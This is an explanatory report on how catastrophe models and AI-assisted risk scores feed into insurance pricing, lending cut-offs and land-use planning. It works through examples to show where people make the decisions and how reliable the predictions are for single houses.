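# Human responsibility for decisions based on AI risk predictions in insurance, lending and land use

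## What does a risk prediction say, and who uses it?

A risk prediction is an estimate of how likely a loss is, or how large it will be, for a property, a person or an area. Modellers began simulating hurricanes and earthquakes for insurers in the late 1980s, and lenders were already scoring borrowers by then. Both industries have since begun to use machine learning, which is software that finds patterns in examples instead of following rules written by a programmer. People use the resulting predictions to price an insurance policy, refuse a loan or deny a developer permission to build on a field. Who is responsible for those decisions depends a good deal on what the prediction meant and who was using it.

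A hypothetical timber-framed house with a twenty-year-old roof stands on a river bend below a wooded slope and would cost $400,000 to rebuild. Its insurer has to decide whether to offer a policy for the next twelve months, and on what terms. A mortgage lender has to decide whether to lend against it for thirty years, and so considers the buyer's income as well as the river. An investor who buys mortgages by the thousand has to decide what to pay for a bundle that includes this one, and will never look at the house individually. The town planner has to decide whether anyone may build on the field next door, and how high the floors must be in houses that could stand for a century.

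The insurer and the lender are underwriting, which *Regulating AI in the financial sector* (Crisanto, Leuterio and colleagues, 2024) defines as working out whether an applicant qualifies for a loan or a policy, and at what price. The investor and the planner do not underwrite, but they may well start from the same simulation. The Actuary's *Insights* lists banks, investment firms and governments among the users of disaster models, though insurers are still the main users.

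### Hazard, exposure and vulnerability

People who study disasters split risk into parts. *Understanding disaster risk*, on the United Nations' disaster risk site PreventionWeb, gives the standard definitions. A hazard is a process or event that may cause harm, such as a flood of a given depth. Exposure means the people, buildings and other assets that the hazard can reach. Vulnerability is whatever makes those people or buildings easier to harm. A flood across an empty meadow is a hazard with nothing exposed to it. A house on tall stilts in that meadow would be exposed, but not very vulnerable.

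Separating hazard, exposure and vulnerability matters for responsibility because different people control each one. The planner controls exposure by allowing or refusing houses. The owner and the building code control most of the vulnerability. Hardly anyone controls the hazard, at least in the time it takes to renew a policy. So when the predicted loss for the house on the river bend goes up, it matters whether a modeller redrew the floodplain or the roof got older, because the owner can repair or replace the roof.

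### How a catastrophe model produces a number

Before 1992, many insurers estimated disaster losses by rules of thumb, such as doubling the largest loss on record, an example given in The Actuary. *Executive (EX) Committee and Plenary* (2025), from the National Association of Insurance Commissioners (NAIC), through which US state insurance regulators set common standards, includes a primer that describes what happened when Hurricane Andrew hit Florida that year. Modellers projected insured losses of up to $13 billion, which insurers working from their own claims history did not believe. The losses came to $15.5 billion, and several insurers failed. Just after a great hurricane, however, an average of past losses may be too high.

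A catastrophe model replaces the short record of real disasters with a long list of simulated ones. NAIC's *Catastrophe Models Property* divides the usual model into four modules:

- The hazard module holds a catalogue of thousands of simulated events. Each has a strength, a path, an annual probability and a footprint, which is a map of how intense the event would be at each place.
- The exposure module holds the insurer's own list of properties, with their locations, building details and insured values, along with the policy terms.
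- The vulnerability module turns intensity into damage with equations known as damage functions. Financial Protection Forum's *Catastrophe Risk Models* (2025) offers a simple case: sustained winds of 150 km/h go with 50% damage. Modellers derive such curves from past claims or from engineering tests.
- The financial module applies deductibles and limits, and so converts damage to the building into a loss for the insurer.

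Suppose the catalogue covers 10,000 simulated years, and the river reaches our house in 100 of them. In 80 of those years the water is shallow and does $40,000 of damage; in the other 20 it is deep and does $200,000. The expected annual loss is the sum of all the losses divided by the number of years:

(80 × $40,000 + 20 × $200,000) ÷ 10,000 = $720 a year.

With a $10,000 deductible on each flood, the insurer's share falls to $620. Neither figure describes any actual year, and the river does not flood in 9,900 of the 10,000 years.

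The same run yields other numbers, and the four users need different ones. The chance of a flood in any one year is 1%, which modellers also express as a "100-year" return period, though the next flood could come in any year. If the years are independent, a 1% annual chance adds up to about 26% over a thirty-year mortgage, so the lender faces a much higher chance of a flood than the insurer does over a twelve-month policy. The chance of a loss above $100,000 is 0.2% a year, and a lender worried about owners who walk away from wrecked houses might care about that figure more than about the $720. The investor needs to know how many of her other houses sit on the same river, because one flood would hit them together. The most useful output for her is the probability that a single event costs the whole bundle more than a given amount. NAIC (2024), in a draft of the same primer, gives the example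 of a 1% chance in a year of an event that costs over $100 million. The expected annual loss of an existing house is of little use to a planner considering an empty field, who would get more help from a map of flood depths.

None of these predictions is a forecast of a particular flood. In the NAIC primer, regulators stress that a catastrophe model gives the probability of losses from events that could occur and does not predict which events will. They add that results can vary significantly between models given the same properties. Judging how far to trust the figure for a single house is a separate and harder problem.

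### Scores for houses and scores for borrowers

Few homebuyers ever see a loss distribution. At most, they see a risk score, which summarizes the prediction as one number or grade. First Street, an American company that sells climate risk data, gives every property it covers both a risk score and an expected annual loss in dollars, according to *Modeling extreme events in a changing climate* by the company's chief science officer, Kearns (2025). The score is easier to read than the distribution but contains less information. A 7 out of 10 could mean frequent shallow floods or rare ruinous ones, depending on how the scale works.

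A credit score looks similar to a property risk score but is calculated quite differently. Statisticians study the records of many past borrowers, some of whom defaulted, to find which features went with default and how much weight to give each. They then apply those weights to a new applicant, mostly using that person's own history of borrowing and repaying. A high score means low risk on the familiar American scale from 300 to 850, but high risk on many property scales.

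The flood score for the house on the river bend contains no such record of past behaviour. NAIC's draft states that catastrophe models do not use the claims history of the location or policy, so a house gets no credit for staying dry for sixty years. Sixty dry years are weak evidence against a 1% annual chance of flooding, since about 55% of houses with that chance would stay dry that long (0.99^60 ≈ 0.55), though the owner may still find it absurd that the model ignores them. Lenders can also discover errors in their scores sooner, because they can compare predicted defaults with real ones within a few years and across many thousands of loans. Major floods and fires are too rare for that, and they strike whole neighbourhoods at once.

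### Where machine learning comes in

Much of what is called an "AI risk score" is based on physics. Kearns describes First Street's models as physics-based. Global climate models work on a grid of about 100 km, which is far too coarse for a street, so the company derives rainfall at 2 km and feeds it into a hydraulic model that calculates where water goes at a resolution of 3 metres. Engineers then estimate where a building's flooring, wiring and machinery are, to work out which components a given depth of water would reach. Kearns describes all this without mentioning AI, and the equations for flowing water don't depend on machine learning.

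Machine learning is used mostly alongside the simulation and sometimes within it. Its most visible use is in analysing aerial photographs. Carrier Management (2026) describes computer vision models that assess roof condition and vegetation from above and inform underwriting, pricing and claims decisions. According to S&P Global (2025), insurers are adding this kind of analysis as a new layer on top of their catastrophe models. The image model produces a description, such as worn shingles or a pine two metres from the wall. This is not yet a prediction of loss, but a homeowner can check whether it is accurate.

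Insurers often do not know when a house was built or how its roof is attached, and machine learning can also help fill in this missing data. The NAIC draft explains the older method, in which the model uses a default from the vendor's own database, such as the typical construction period for that kind of building in that area. A machine learning model can make a more specific guess from photographs, permits and neighbouring houses. Both methods assign the house an attribute that nobody has observed, and the regulators note that every assumption adds uncertainty. Uncertainty also grows when the software can match an address only to a postcode. This is a serious problem for flood and wildfire, because the hazard can change a lot within a short distance.

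Modellers also use machine learning because it is fast. A detailed flood simulation takes a lot of computing, and a catalogue needs thousands of floods. Modellers can run the full physics simulation for a sample of storms, train a neural network on the results and use it to approximate the rest. Such a network, usually called an emulator, can at best reproduce the simulation, including its errors.

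Predictions of loan default are based on patterns learned from data, without an underlying physical model. Crisanto and colleagues report that banks have used machine learning in credit underwriting for many years to score applicants, value collateral and calculate interest rates. If a lender uses one algorithm to value a house and another to score the buyer, a single mortgage application involves two learned models.

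The best count of machine learning use among home insurers is already old. *2022-23 Home Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning Survey Analysis* (Gaffney, 2023) covers 194 of the larger home insurers, surveyed by ten US states. Of these, 136 (about 70%) used machine learning, planned to use it or planned to explore it. NAIC staff later described this figure to New York legislators as "adoption or planned adoption", although it includes insurers that only planned to explore machine learning. Only 47% reported using such models in underwriting and 35% in rating (setting prices). The survey deliberately excluded older statistical techniques, which the state experts behind it understood most home insurers still used to set rates. The share using machine learning has very likely risen since.

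### From a prediction to a decision

A risk prediction estimates what is likely to happen, but it doesn't determine what to do about it. If four insurers received the same prediction of $720 for the house on the river bend, one might charge more, another might exclude flood, a third might ask for the boiler to be raised, and the last might decline to insure the house. Their choices depend on how much loss each can bear, which customers it wants and what the law allows, none of which appears in a satellite image. Similarly, when a score of 7 leads to a refusal, it is because somebody decided that 7 was too high.

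Software can carry out that second step too, which makes the two steps hard to tell apart from outside. An insurer writes a rule (decline everything at 8 or above), the computer applies it, and the letter to the homeowner cites the score as if it were the decision. In Gaffney's survey, 91 companies used machine learning in underwriting, and one of the leading uses was a category that combined automated denials with inputs to denials that were not automated. That category doesn't show how often a person made the decision. About half of the underwriting models automated a decision, a third supported a human decision (roughly, by supplying information) and a sixth augmented one (roughly, by recommending an answer). Gaffney cautions that some of the detailed answers are less credible because so few insurers used advanced models for underwriting and pricing, so these fractions are a rough guide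 at best.

A person can hold one of three positions in such a process:

| Position | Usual label | At the insurer of the house on the river bend |
|---|---|---|
| Approves each case | In the loop | An underwriter opens the file, sees the recommendation and accepts or rejects it |
| Monitors exceptions | On the loop | A supervisor sees only the files that the software flags, say because the roof grade and the inspection report disagree |
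| Sets the rules | In command | A manager chooses the model, the cut-off score and the kinds of case that go to a person |

One employee may hold two of these positions, and the positions do not correspond exactly to formal accountability. Crisanto and colleagues distinguish the model's owner, who has overall responsibility for its development and use, from the developers who build and test it and the users, typically credit officers or underwriters, who rely on its output. They also point out that firms automate to save labour, but every case that a person must approve reduces the saving.

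These positions involve two kinds of checking, case review and institutional oversight. In case review, a person checks one recommendation before or after it takes effect. Institutional oversight covers the model itself and the organisation that uses it, for example by testing a year of refusals for errors that no single file would reveal. An underwriter who reviews individual cases may never notice that the image model mistakes solar panels for roof damage across a county, and an auditor who finds that error may not know about a particular property, such as the house on the river bend.

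People who review cases are prone to automation bias, the tendency to follow a computer's recommendation even when other evidence shows that it is wrong. For example, an underwriter may accept a "poor roof" grade even when a recent inspection report shows that the roof is sound.

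## Where do people decide between the prediction and the premium, loan or building rule?

By the time an underwriter opens the file on the river-bend house, other people have chosen what the software predicts, which vendor supplies it and what score is too high. Lenders and planners face much the same choices.

| Decision | Insurer | Lender | Planner |
|---|---|---|---|
| What to predict | The chance of a fire, or the average loss in dollars | The chance of default, or the loss after a default | Where water goes, or how deep it gets |
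| Which data and model to buy | Averages for a postcode, or a catastrophe model | The borrower's record alone, or hazard data as well | Which flood map, with or without levees |
| Where to set the cut-off | The highest score it will insure | The highest default probability it will accept | The flood chance above which nobody may build |
| What to add | Risk charge, expenses, profit | Interest margin | Extra floor height for safety |
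| When to allow an override | Which files an underwriter may decide | Which refusals a loan officer may reverse | Which sites may get an exception |
| Who hears a complaint | An agent, an appeals desk or the regulator | A complaints desk or the regulator | An appeal board or a court |

### What to predict, and with whose model

If a second house stood on a wooded ridge where the danger was wildfire, its insurer could ask how likely a fire is to reach it, how much fire will cost per year on average, or how its risk ranks against that of other houses. The likelihood doesn't account for how well the house would withstand a fire, and the ranking doesn't include a dollar amount.

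A poor choice of what counts as a bad outcome can undermine every later step. In *Weather Warriors*, Qin, Xie and colleagues (2025) built a model to judge whether insurers should cover Ireland and the Chinese province of Zhejiang as extreme weather increases. They used the year with the lowest insurer profit as their example of a year when insuring was a bad idea. But profits also fall for reasons unrelated to weather, and they note that Irish insurers' margins dropped sharply in 2008 along with the country's income per head. The reported accuracies of 80% and 88% also deserve little weight because they are based on 23 years of data and 23 synthetic data points.

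Data can suit one decision and not another. Bourdeau‐Brien, Thistlethwaite and colleagues (2026), in *Designing Flood Insurance to Maximize Public Benefits in High‐Risk Areas*, estimated flood losses for 9.8 million Canadian homes to help design a national insurance programme. They didn't know which houses had basements, so they assigned basements, storeys and rebuilding costs at random to match the statistics for each small census area. They expect the errors to largely cancel out across the country, which is reasonable for a national budget. But if an insurer used the same data to price individual policies, a family could be charged for the risk of a basement it doesn't have.

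People at the insurer then decide whether to buy a model or build one. In Gaffney's survey, third parties had developed 42% of the models that home insurers listed for all purposes, though insurers had built most of their underwriting models themselves. The best evidence on how these choices affect prices comes from *How Are Insurance Markets Adapting to Climate Change?* (Boomhower, Fowlie and colleagues, 2024), which reconstructed what six large California insurers would have charged for the same 100,000 houses under their 2021 rates. The five insurers that operated statewide had nearly the same average price, around $2,400 a year, but the highest and lowest quotes for the same house differed by almost $1,500 on average.

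These insurers measured wildfire risk in very different ways. Two set wildfire prices by ZIP code, the American postcode. Allstate and Nationwide used a score from 5 to 100 sold by CoreLogic, a property data company. USAA used a catastrophe model to set its ZIP code prices, and State Farm used catastrophe models to set a price for each square kilometre. Boomhower and colleagues think cost explains much of this variation. A licence for an advanced wildfire model costs millions of dollars a year, not counting staff and regulatory approvals, so an insurer with few customers in fire-prone areas may sensibly decide not to buy one.

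That decision can raise homeowners' premiums, because an insurer with coarse information has to worry about which customers it attracts. If it quotes less than State Farm for a house, State Farm may know about a risk it has missed. Economists call this problem the winner's curse. For CoreLogic scores below 50, Allstate, Nationwide and State Farm all charged close to the average expected wildfire loss plus a margin for risk. Above that, State Farm stayed near the average, while Allstate charged roughly as if each house were riskier than 90% of the houses with the same score, and Nationwide charged even more. The authors' preferred explanation is that owners of ordinary houses with these higher scores were paying partly for what Allstate or Nationwide had chosen not to find out. However, they cannot rule out that some insurers dislike uncertainty more than others, and they could not see which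 company insured which homeowner.

The California Department of Insurance's *Wildfire Catastrophe Model Checklist* (2025) has one set of requirements for information about a model and another for disclosures about how a particular insurer uses it.

### From expected loss to premium

Suppose that the house on the ridge would cost $500,000 to rebuild and that a fire reaching it would destroy 60% of it on average. Its expected annual loss is the rebuilding cost multiplied by the annual probability of a fire and by the share destroyed. If one model gives a probability of 0.4% and another gives 1%, the insurer gets two answers:

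$500,000 × 0.004 × 0.6 = $1,200

$500,000 × 0.01 × 0.6 = $3,000

Neither is a premium yet. Werner and Modlin (2016), in *Basic Ratemaking*, a textbook for actuaries, define the premium as expected losses plus the cost of handling claims, other expenses and profit. Some of those expenses, such as head office overheads, do not depend on the premium, while others, such as agents' commissions, rise with it, as a study note from the Casualty Actuarial Society explains. To keep the illustration simple, let the insurer add a $300 risk charge and set aside 25% of the premium for all expenses and profit. The expected loss and the risk charge then have to fit into the other 75%:

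($1,200 + $300) ÷ 0.75 = $2,000

($3,000 + $300) ÷ 0.75 = $4,400

The predictions differ by $1,800, but the premiums differ by $2,400 because commissions and similar costs grow with the price. These figures cover only wildfire, while a real policy also covers theft, burst pipes and other losses.

The risk charge exists because houses on a ridge tend to burn together. The insurer must hold spare capital for a terrible year, or buy insurance of its own (reinsurance), and both cost money. In the formula that Boomhower and colleagues use, the charge depends on the cost of capital, on how much the extra house widens the swings in the insurer's total losses, and on how bad a year the insurer intends to survive. Management and solvency regulators decide that last item. For wildfire in California, the authors arrive at about $0.18 for each extra dollar of expected loss, assuming an insurer with 30%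 of the market in high-hazard areas. Bourdeau‐Brien and colleagues took a blunter approach to Canadian floods and added 80% to the expected insured loss to cover commissions, administration, reinsurance, profit and hotel bills, based on earlier studies. Applied to the imaginary house, the rules give different prices for the same prediction:

| Pricing rule | Expected loss of $1,200 | Expected loss of $3,000 |
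|---|---|---|
| $300 risk charge, then 25% of premium | $2,000 | $4,400 |
| Risk charge of 18% of the loss, then 25% of premium | $1,888 | $4,720 |
| 80% on top of the loss | $2,160 | $5,400 |

The choice of model matters more than the choice of rule here, but the rule still moves the higher premium by up to $1,000.

Even then, the insurer may charge the customer something other than the actuary's figure. Werner and Modlin devote a chapter to what management should consider before setting final rates, including regulation and competitors. In California, a request to raise rates by more than 6.9% can lead to an expensive public hearing. Boomhower and colleagues looked at 636 requests filed between 2008 and 2023 and found them bunched at 6.9%. Loss calculations alone are unlikely to have produced the same number so often.

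California insurers also largely decide how much to discount a premium for protective measures, subject to the regulator's approval of their rates. According to the California Department of Insurance's *FAQ Mitigation in Rating Plans and Wildfire Risk Models Regulation*, they must give a separate discount for each measure on a mandatory list, but the minimum is $1. The rule also requires insurers to reward these measures through the premium and not by adjusting the risk score. An owner who does the work may therefore pay less but keep the same score, and an insurer that uses the score to decide whom to drop could still drop them.

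### The cut-off

Suppose the insurer of the ridge house declines to renew any policy where the annual chance of a fire exceeds 0.5%. It would renew the policy at $2,000 if it used the first model, but not renew it at all if it used the second. An error in the prediction changes a price roughly in proportion, but near a cut-off the owner can lose the whole policy because of a very small error.

Insurers change these cutoffs, sometimes by a lot. In January 2026, California's regulator allowed Standard Guaranty Insurance Company to lower the cutoff for one of its home insurance programmes. The company had refused homes that scored 7 or more on FireLine, a wildfire score sold by the data company Verisk, and it now refuses homes that score 3 or more. A home with a score of 4 therefore became ineligible without any change in its score. Insurify's *California Home Insurer Allowed to Drop 1,300-Plus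 Policies in High Wildfire Risk* reports that the change meant 1,363 non-renewals, about 72% of the programme.

Other insurers have set different cutoffs on the same scale. In *Do you know your home's wildfire risk score?*, an older article republished by United Policyholders, an executive at Mercury Insurance says its limit is 12, while a local agent reports that Bamboo Insurance had just begun refusing homes that score 2 or higher. Boomhower and colleagues found similar variation in how insurers used the CoreLogic score in 2021. Allstate and Nationwide generally accepted no new homes scoring above 30, although CoreLogic counts scores below 50 as low risk. State Farm accepted far more higher-scoring homes.

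Insurers refuse some applications before anyone looks at the house. The California Assembly Democratic Caucus (2024) told homeowners that some insurers list ZIP codes where they will write no new policies, while non-renewals depend more on the individual property. Even in non-renewals, though, a property's wildfire score may be the only characteristic that counts. United Policyholders' *Is this the solution to California's soaring insurance prices due to wildfire* cites a 2019 filing in which Allstate classed every policy above certain score thresholds as ineligible for renewal.

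A price cap can also act as a cut-off. Suppose regulation holds the premium for the ridge house to $3,500. After the insurer takes out 25% and the $300 risk charge, $2,325 remains for losses, enough to cover an annual fire probability of about 0.78%. Above that probability, the insurer expects to lose money and has a reason to refuse coverage. Boomhower and colleagues suspect that something like this happened in California, especially among insurers whose coarse models made them want to charge more. If so, the regulator shares responsibility for who gets insurance, even if it never looked at a risk score.

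Governments that design insurance programmes draw such lines openly. Bourdeau‐Brien and colleagues compared two versions of a Canadian scheme using the same simulated floods. One excluded about 56,000 households whose premiums would be very high for their income. The other raised the limit on premiums to 3.5% of after-tax income, paid larger subsidies and excluded 13,600 households. The second version would cost the public $734 million a year, against $403 million for the first. The flood model can produce both estimates, but people have to decide whether covering the additional households is worth another $331 million a year.

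### How a lender turns hazard into a refusal

A lender's cut-off follows from what it stands to gain and lose. Call the probability of default p, the lender's gain from a repaid loan G, and its loss on a default L. Its average profit is (1 − p) × G − p × L, which is positive when

p < G ÷ (G + L).

In an illustrative case, a bank would earn $6,000 on a $300,000 mortgage if the borrower repays. If the bank expects to lose $60,000 on a default, the cut-off for default risk is 6,000 ÷ 66,000, or 9.1%. If it expects to lose $90,000, the cut-off falls to 6.25%. The same applicant, with an 8% chance of default, would get the loan in the first case and be refused in the second.

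A bank could easily raise its estimate of the loss after a default from $60,000 to $90,000 because of a flood map. *Climate Risk Stress Testing in California* (Panda and Saha, 2026) starts from the usual banking formula, in which expected loss is the probability of default times the share lost on default times the amount outstanding. It lets local hazard change the first two terms, since a flood can damage the borrower's finances and make the house hard to sell. If the bank assumes it would lose 20% of the loan after a default, the expected loss for our applicant is 0.08 × 0.20 × $300,000 = $4,800. If somebody at the bank decides that houses near the river will sell badly and raises the share to 30%, the expected loss becomes $7,200.

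Hazard can raise the default probability too. Panda and Saha multiply the borrower's ordinary probability by an exponential term in which each influence has a weight. With a hazard index of 1 and a weight of 0.2, our applicant's 8% becomes 8% × e^0.2, or 9.8%, and the bank would refuse the loan even under the more generous cut-off. The formula can also lower the probability to reflect adaptation, such as flood-proofing, if the bank chooses to include it. Panda and Saha don't estimate the weights. A bank could fit them to its own loan records, but where floods are rare the records may contain almost no relevant data, and the bank then has to set the hazard weight by judgement.

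Instead of refusing the 8% applicant, the lender could raise the interest rate. With a possible loss of $90,000, it would break even if it earned about $7,830 from a repaid loan, although a higher rate may itself make default more likely. An insurer's non-renewal can also raise the housing costs of a borrower who was managing well. Most mortgage lenders require home insurance, and if the owner has none, the lender buys a policy on the owner's behalf. Boomhower and colleagues note that such a policy typically costs more and covers only the bank's interest in the house.

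### How an investor screens a portfolio

The mortgage investor might tell her staff to reject any house with more than a 1% annual chance of flooding. They would then accept a bundle of 100 mortgages on houses that each have a 0.9% chance but all stand on the same stretch of river, so they flood together. They would reject a bundle of 100 mortgages on houses that each have a 1.1% chance but stand on 100 different rivers that flood independently. Yet the first bundle has a 0.9% chance each year of all 100 houses flooding at once, while the chance that even ten houses in the second flood in the same year is well under one in a million.

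Her staff applied the rule correctly, but it covered houses one at a time, and her problem was the concentration of risk across them. Panda and Saha warn that holdings spread across many industries may still depend heavily on one place or one hazard. They also discuss the risk to investors who lend to local governments. A county that keeps paying for flood defences and repairs may become a riskier borrower even without a major disaster.

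Panda and Saha's proposed measure of portfolio risk combines changes in the market value of the holdings with expected credit losses, under a scenario such as a severe wildfire season. The investor has to choose the scenario and how much weight to give credit losses. Panda and Saha say the scenarios are not forecasts, so choosing a mild one is also the investor's decision.

### Where a planner draws the line

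The 1% annual flood chance that comes to 26% over a mortgage keeps growing over the life of a building. With p now standing for the annual flood chance, and the years again independent, the chance of at least one flood in n years is 1 − (1 − p)^n:

| Annual chance | Over 30 years | Over 100 years |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 26% | 63% |
| 0.2% | about 6% | 18% |

A planner could forbid houses where the annual chance of flooding is above 1%, or set a stricter limit of 0.2%. Planners can't choose between these limits from hydrology alone. A 1% annual chance adds up to about a one in four chance of a flood during a 30-year mortgage. One town may consider that reckless, while another may tolerate it if the water would be shallow and the alternative is no new housing.

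Comparing costs and damage in dollars helps a planner decide where to apply a building rule, but it doesn't settle the question. Suppose that a flood would do $100,000 of damage to each new house and that raising the floors would prevent it for $15,000 a house. On land with a 1% annual chance of flooding, raising the floor prevents an average of $30,000 of damage over thirty years, so the decision is easy. On land with a 0.2% chance, it prevents $6,000 over thirty years but $20,000 over a hundred. The decision there depends on whether the planner counts damage over the first mortgage or the whole life of the building, and on how much weight she gives to damage eighty years from now. These sums also leave out the danger to life, and they don't show who bears the risk of floods (future residents) or the burden of a stricter rule (people who cannot find a home).

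### What remains for the reviewer

Most of the decisions that determine a case's outcome are made before it reaches a human reviewer. Managers also decide how much discretion the reviewer has. According to a Mercury executive, the company's underwriters had no discretion over houses with a FireLine score above 12. For houses with lower scores, the score made up perhaps 30% to 50% of the underwriting decision, and factors such as roofing materials and the cleared space around the house could change the outcome.

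Owners usually have little information when they complain. Colorado's insurance regulator has told property insurers to give applicants, and policyholders every year, a notice with the wildfire score, the insurer's range of scores, the available discounts and any appeal rights, according to PropertyCasualty360's *Colorado written notices to policyholders regarding risk scores and mitigation discounts* (2026). An owner needs at least this information to dispute a decision. In Gaffney's 2023 survey, 60% of the insurers that answered the question let customers challenge or correct their data for pricing and underwriting beyond what federal credit-reporting law requires, but many insurers did not answer. Correcting the data helps if the insurer has the wrong roof on file, but not if the data are right and the owner objects to the insurer's cut-off.

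In the earlier example of the house on the ridge, one model puts the annual chance of fire at 1%. The owner has since replaced the roof and sent photographs, and the underwriter agrees that a fire would now destroy 40% of the house instead of 60%. This lowers the expected loss to $2,000 and the premium to about $3,070. But the company's cut-off is a 0.5% annual chance of a fire reaching the house, and a new roof does not change that chance. However careful the underwriter was, the owner still loses the policy unless the underwriter has permission to override the cut-off or a manager is willing to raise it.

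## How reliable is a risk prediction for a single house?

One model gives the house on the ridge a 0.4% annual chance of fire and the other gives it 1%, and the insurer's cut-off lies between them. Sixty years without a fire would be weak evidence of which is right, as sixty dry years were for the house on the river bend. Modellers therefore have to test predictions on many houses at once, but a model can do well in such a test even if its probability for every house is wrong.

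### Calibration and ranking

Suppose that a wildfire reaches 200 houses. Of the 100 with tile roofs, 10 burn; of the 100 with wooden roofs, 30 burn. Three models had estimated each house's chance of burning if a fire came:

| | Tile roof | Wooden roof | Houses expected to burn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 10% | 30% | 40 |
| Model B | 20% | 60% | 80 |
| Model C | 20% | 20% | 40 |
| What happened | 10% | 30% | 40 |

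Model A is calibrated, meaning that its predicted frequencies match the observed ones. Model B ranks the houses in the same order, so an insurer deciding which roofs to inspect could use either. But an insurer that set premiums with Model B would charge for twice the real losses. Model C is also calibrated, since 20% of the houses it rated at 20% burned. But it doesn't distinguish tile roofs from wood ones, so its prediction is wrong for every house even though its predicted total is correct.

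Statisticians often use the AUC to measure how well a model ranks houses by risk. It is the chance that a randomly chosen house that burned had a higher score than a randomly chosen house that survived, counting ties as half. Perfect ranking gives 1 and guessing gives 0.5. Models A and B both get 0.66, and Model C gets 0.5.

If the insurer had used Model A and refused every house with a wooden roof, it would have insured 10 of the 40 houses that burned (misses) and refused 70 of the 160 that survived (false alarms). Model A is perfectly calibrated in this example, so better calibration would not remove these errors. Most houses with a 30% chance of burning survive, so a house's survival doesn't show that its score was too high.

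### Why a model can be right about a county and wrong about a house

Errors about single houses can cancel out over a whole county, as with the randomly assigned basements in the Canadian flood study. But errors in the same direction, such as those from leaving out every street drain, add up and can make the county total wrong too.

Terrain is one source of error. First Street's chief science officer gives the resolution of its flood model as 3 metres. But *National‐Scale Flood Hazard Data Unfit for Urban Risk Management* (Schubert, Mach and Sanders, 2024) examined a version that ran its simulation on ground heights spaced 30 metres apart. The company then subtracted the ground heights on a finer map from the simulated water heights to get a depth for each 3-metre cell. The finer map shows where the ground dips, but it cannot show how a wall or raised road missing from the simulation would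 have diverted the water.

Drains and levees matter just as much in a city. First Street's modellers generally lacked local surveys of levee heights, so they assumed channels could carry as much water as local flood defence standards implied. When Schubert and colleagues added 153,280 street drain inlets to their own model of Los Angeles, the area under water in a 1%-annual-chance flood fell by about two-thirds in their urban sample area.

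Even with a perfect flood map, predicting the damage to a single house requires knowing the height of its lowest finished floor, because a flood does much more damage once it reaches that level. Raja, Li and Gong (2026) report in *A geostatistical imputation of first floor elevation data for mapping flood vulnerability* that most buildings in American floodplains have no accurate record of this height. Having a surveyor certify it costs about $600 on average. Researchers have tried estimating it from street photographs, but trees hide the doors, some owners have had their houses blurred, and photographs taken before a renovation show the old building. Raja and colleagues instead estimated missing heights from nearby buildings of the same type. Their typical error was about one foot in the town with the most accurate estimates, out of three in New Jersey.

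An error of one foot in a house's floor height can change the premium substantially. In the earlier example of the house on the river bend, shallow floods accounted for $320 of the expected annual loss of $720. Suppose those floods would reach nine inches above the floor height used in the model. If the real floor is a foot higher, they would do little damage, and the expected loss would drop to about $400. The same error occurs if the owner raises the floor and nobody updates the record.

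Finally, modellers have few disasters to learn from. Jeremy Porter, First Street's head of climate implications research, told Smart Cities Dive that federal flood insurance claims go back roughly 40 years. A flood with a 1% annual chance has about a one in three chance of occurring at a given place in 40 years.

### Two flood models in Los Angeles

Schubert and colleagues compared First Street's flood data for Los Angeles County with two versions of their own model. The first, PRIMo, included detailed terrain, levees, flood channels and large culverts, and the second, PRIMo-Drain, added street drains. They ran both versions for floods with a 1% and a 5% annual chance and counted land as flooded where the water was more than 30 centimetres deep. They matched the results to 1.77 million parcels of land.

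To measure agreement, they took the area that both models flooded and divided it by the area that at least one of them flooded. For the 1% flood the differences grew as the scale got finer:

| Scale | Measure | First Street and PRIMo | First Street and PRIMo-Drain |
|---|---|---|---|
| County | People exposed | 495,000 and 425,000 | 495,000 and about 290,000 |
| Municipality (85 of them) | Typical ratio between the two estimates of people exposed | About 4 | 7.2 |
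| 3-metre cell | Agreement on flooded area | 24% | 20% |

For the 5% flood, agreement fell to 16% with either version.

The 24% is the area that both models mapped as flooded, as a share of the area that either did. Press accounts describe it as the chance that the two models agree on which properties are at risk, but the index compares small squares of ground, and two models can flood different corners of the same garden. For every 100 hectares that PRIMo mapped as flooded, First Street mapped 191, and about 56 hectares were in both. The overlap was therefore a little over half of PRIMo's flood zone and less than a third of First Street's. The index leaves out all the land that both models kept dry, so it doesn't mean that three-quarters of the county's homes have the wrong rating. The paper's abstract gives the 24% just after discussing PRIMo-Drain, whose own figure is 20%. The National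 Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration's summary of the work uses "about 20 percent".

The choice of model also changed which social groups appeared to be most exposed. Schubert and colleagues measured inequality with an index, treating 0.1 as weak and 0.2 as strong. For the 1% flood, the PRIMo models showed Black residents strongly overexposed, White residents strongly underexposed and residents of disadvantaged neighbourhoods slightly overexposed. First Street's data showed White residents slightly overexposed and residents of disadvantaged neighbourhoods slightly underexposed. For the 5% flood, First Street's data showed White residents strongly overexposed, while the PRIMo models showed no strong inequality among residents. A city that directed flood money to the most exposed group could therefore pick a different group depending on the model and the size of flood it planned for.

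This doesn't prove that First Street was wrong. Schubert and colleagues think their data are probably more accurate but write that "we can't say for sure". They had no large recent flood to test against, and they tuned the drains in PRIMo-Drain to match the county's design standard, which real drains may not meet. Schubert and Sanders also disclose that they hold equity in a company called Zeppelin Floods.

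### First Street's reply and later tests

Porter told Smart Cities Dive that the two models were simply different and that a third would differ from both. He also said the researchers had used a several-year-old version of First Street's model, but called the changes since then "not terribly" large. First Street also compared both models with past claims to the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) in the city of Los Angeles, and Porter said First Street's matched them slightly better. Sanders replied that claims are an imperfect guide, because many Californians who live outside flood zones buy federal flood insurance to cover mudslides.

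First Street's comparison has some value because it used real losses, but a slightly better match doesn't help an owner much if both models match those losses poorly. Porter himself said that nobody should expect a high correlation between 40 years of claims and a map of the 1% flood.

*Flooding is Not Like Filling a Bath* (Sanders, Wing and Bates, 2024) collects nine tests of physics-based models against real floods, scored in the same way as the Los Angeles comparison. The scores ranged from 0.47 to 0.91, and five exceeded 0.65, which other researchers have proposed as the minimum for local use on inland floodplains. Two of these three authors work at Fathom, a flood modelling company. The scores look much better than 24%, but the tests are easier in one respect because the modellers knew which storm they were simulating, while the maker of a 1% flood map must also estimate how large that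 flood would be.

*Validation and Comparison of U.S. Loss Estimates from Catastrophe Flood Models* (Dusseau, Zobel and Schwalm, 2026) is the broadest later test, covering seven American flood models. It compares average yearly losses per $1,000 of insurance and does not repeat the Los Angeles comparison. The models behind federal flood insurance prices predicted losses of $1.80, against $1.74 in the programme's claims since 1978. The close match depends partly on the period, because claims since 2000 alone give $2.37.

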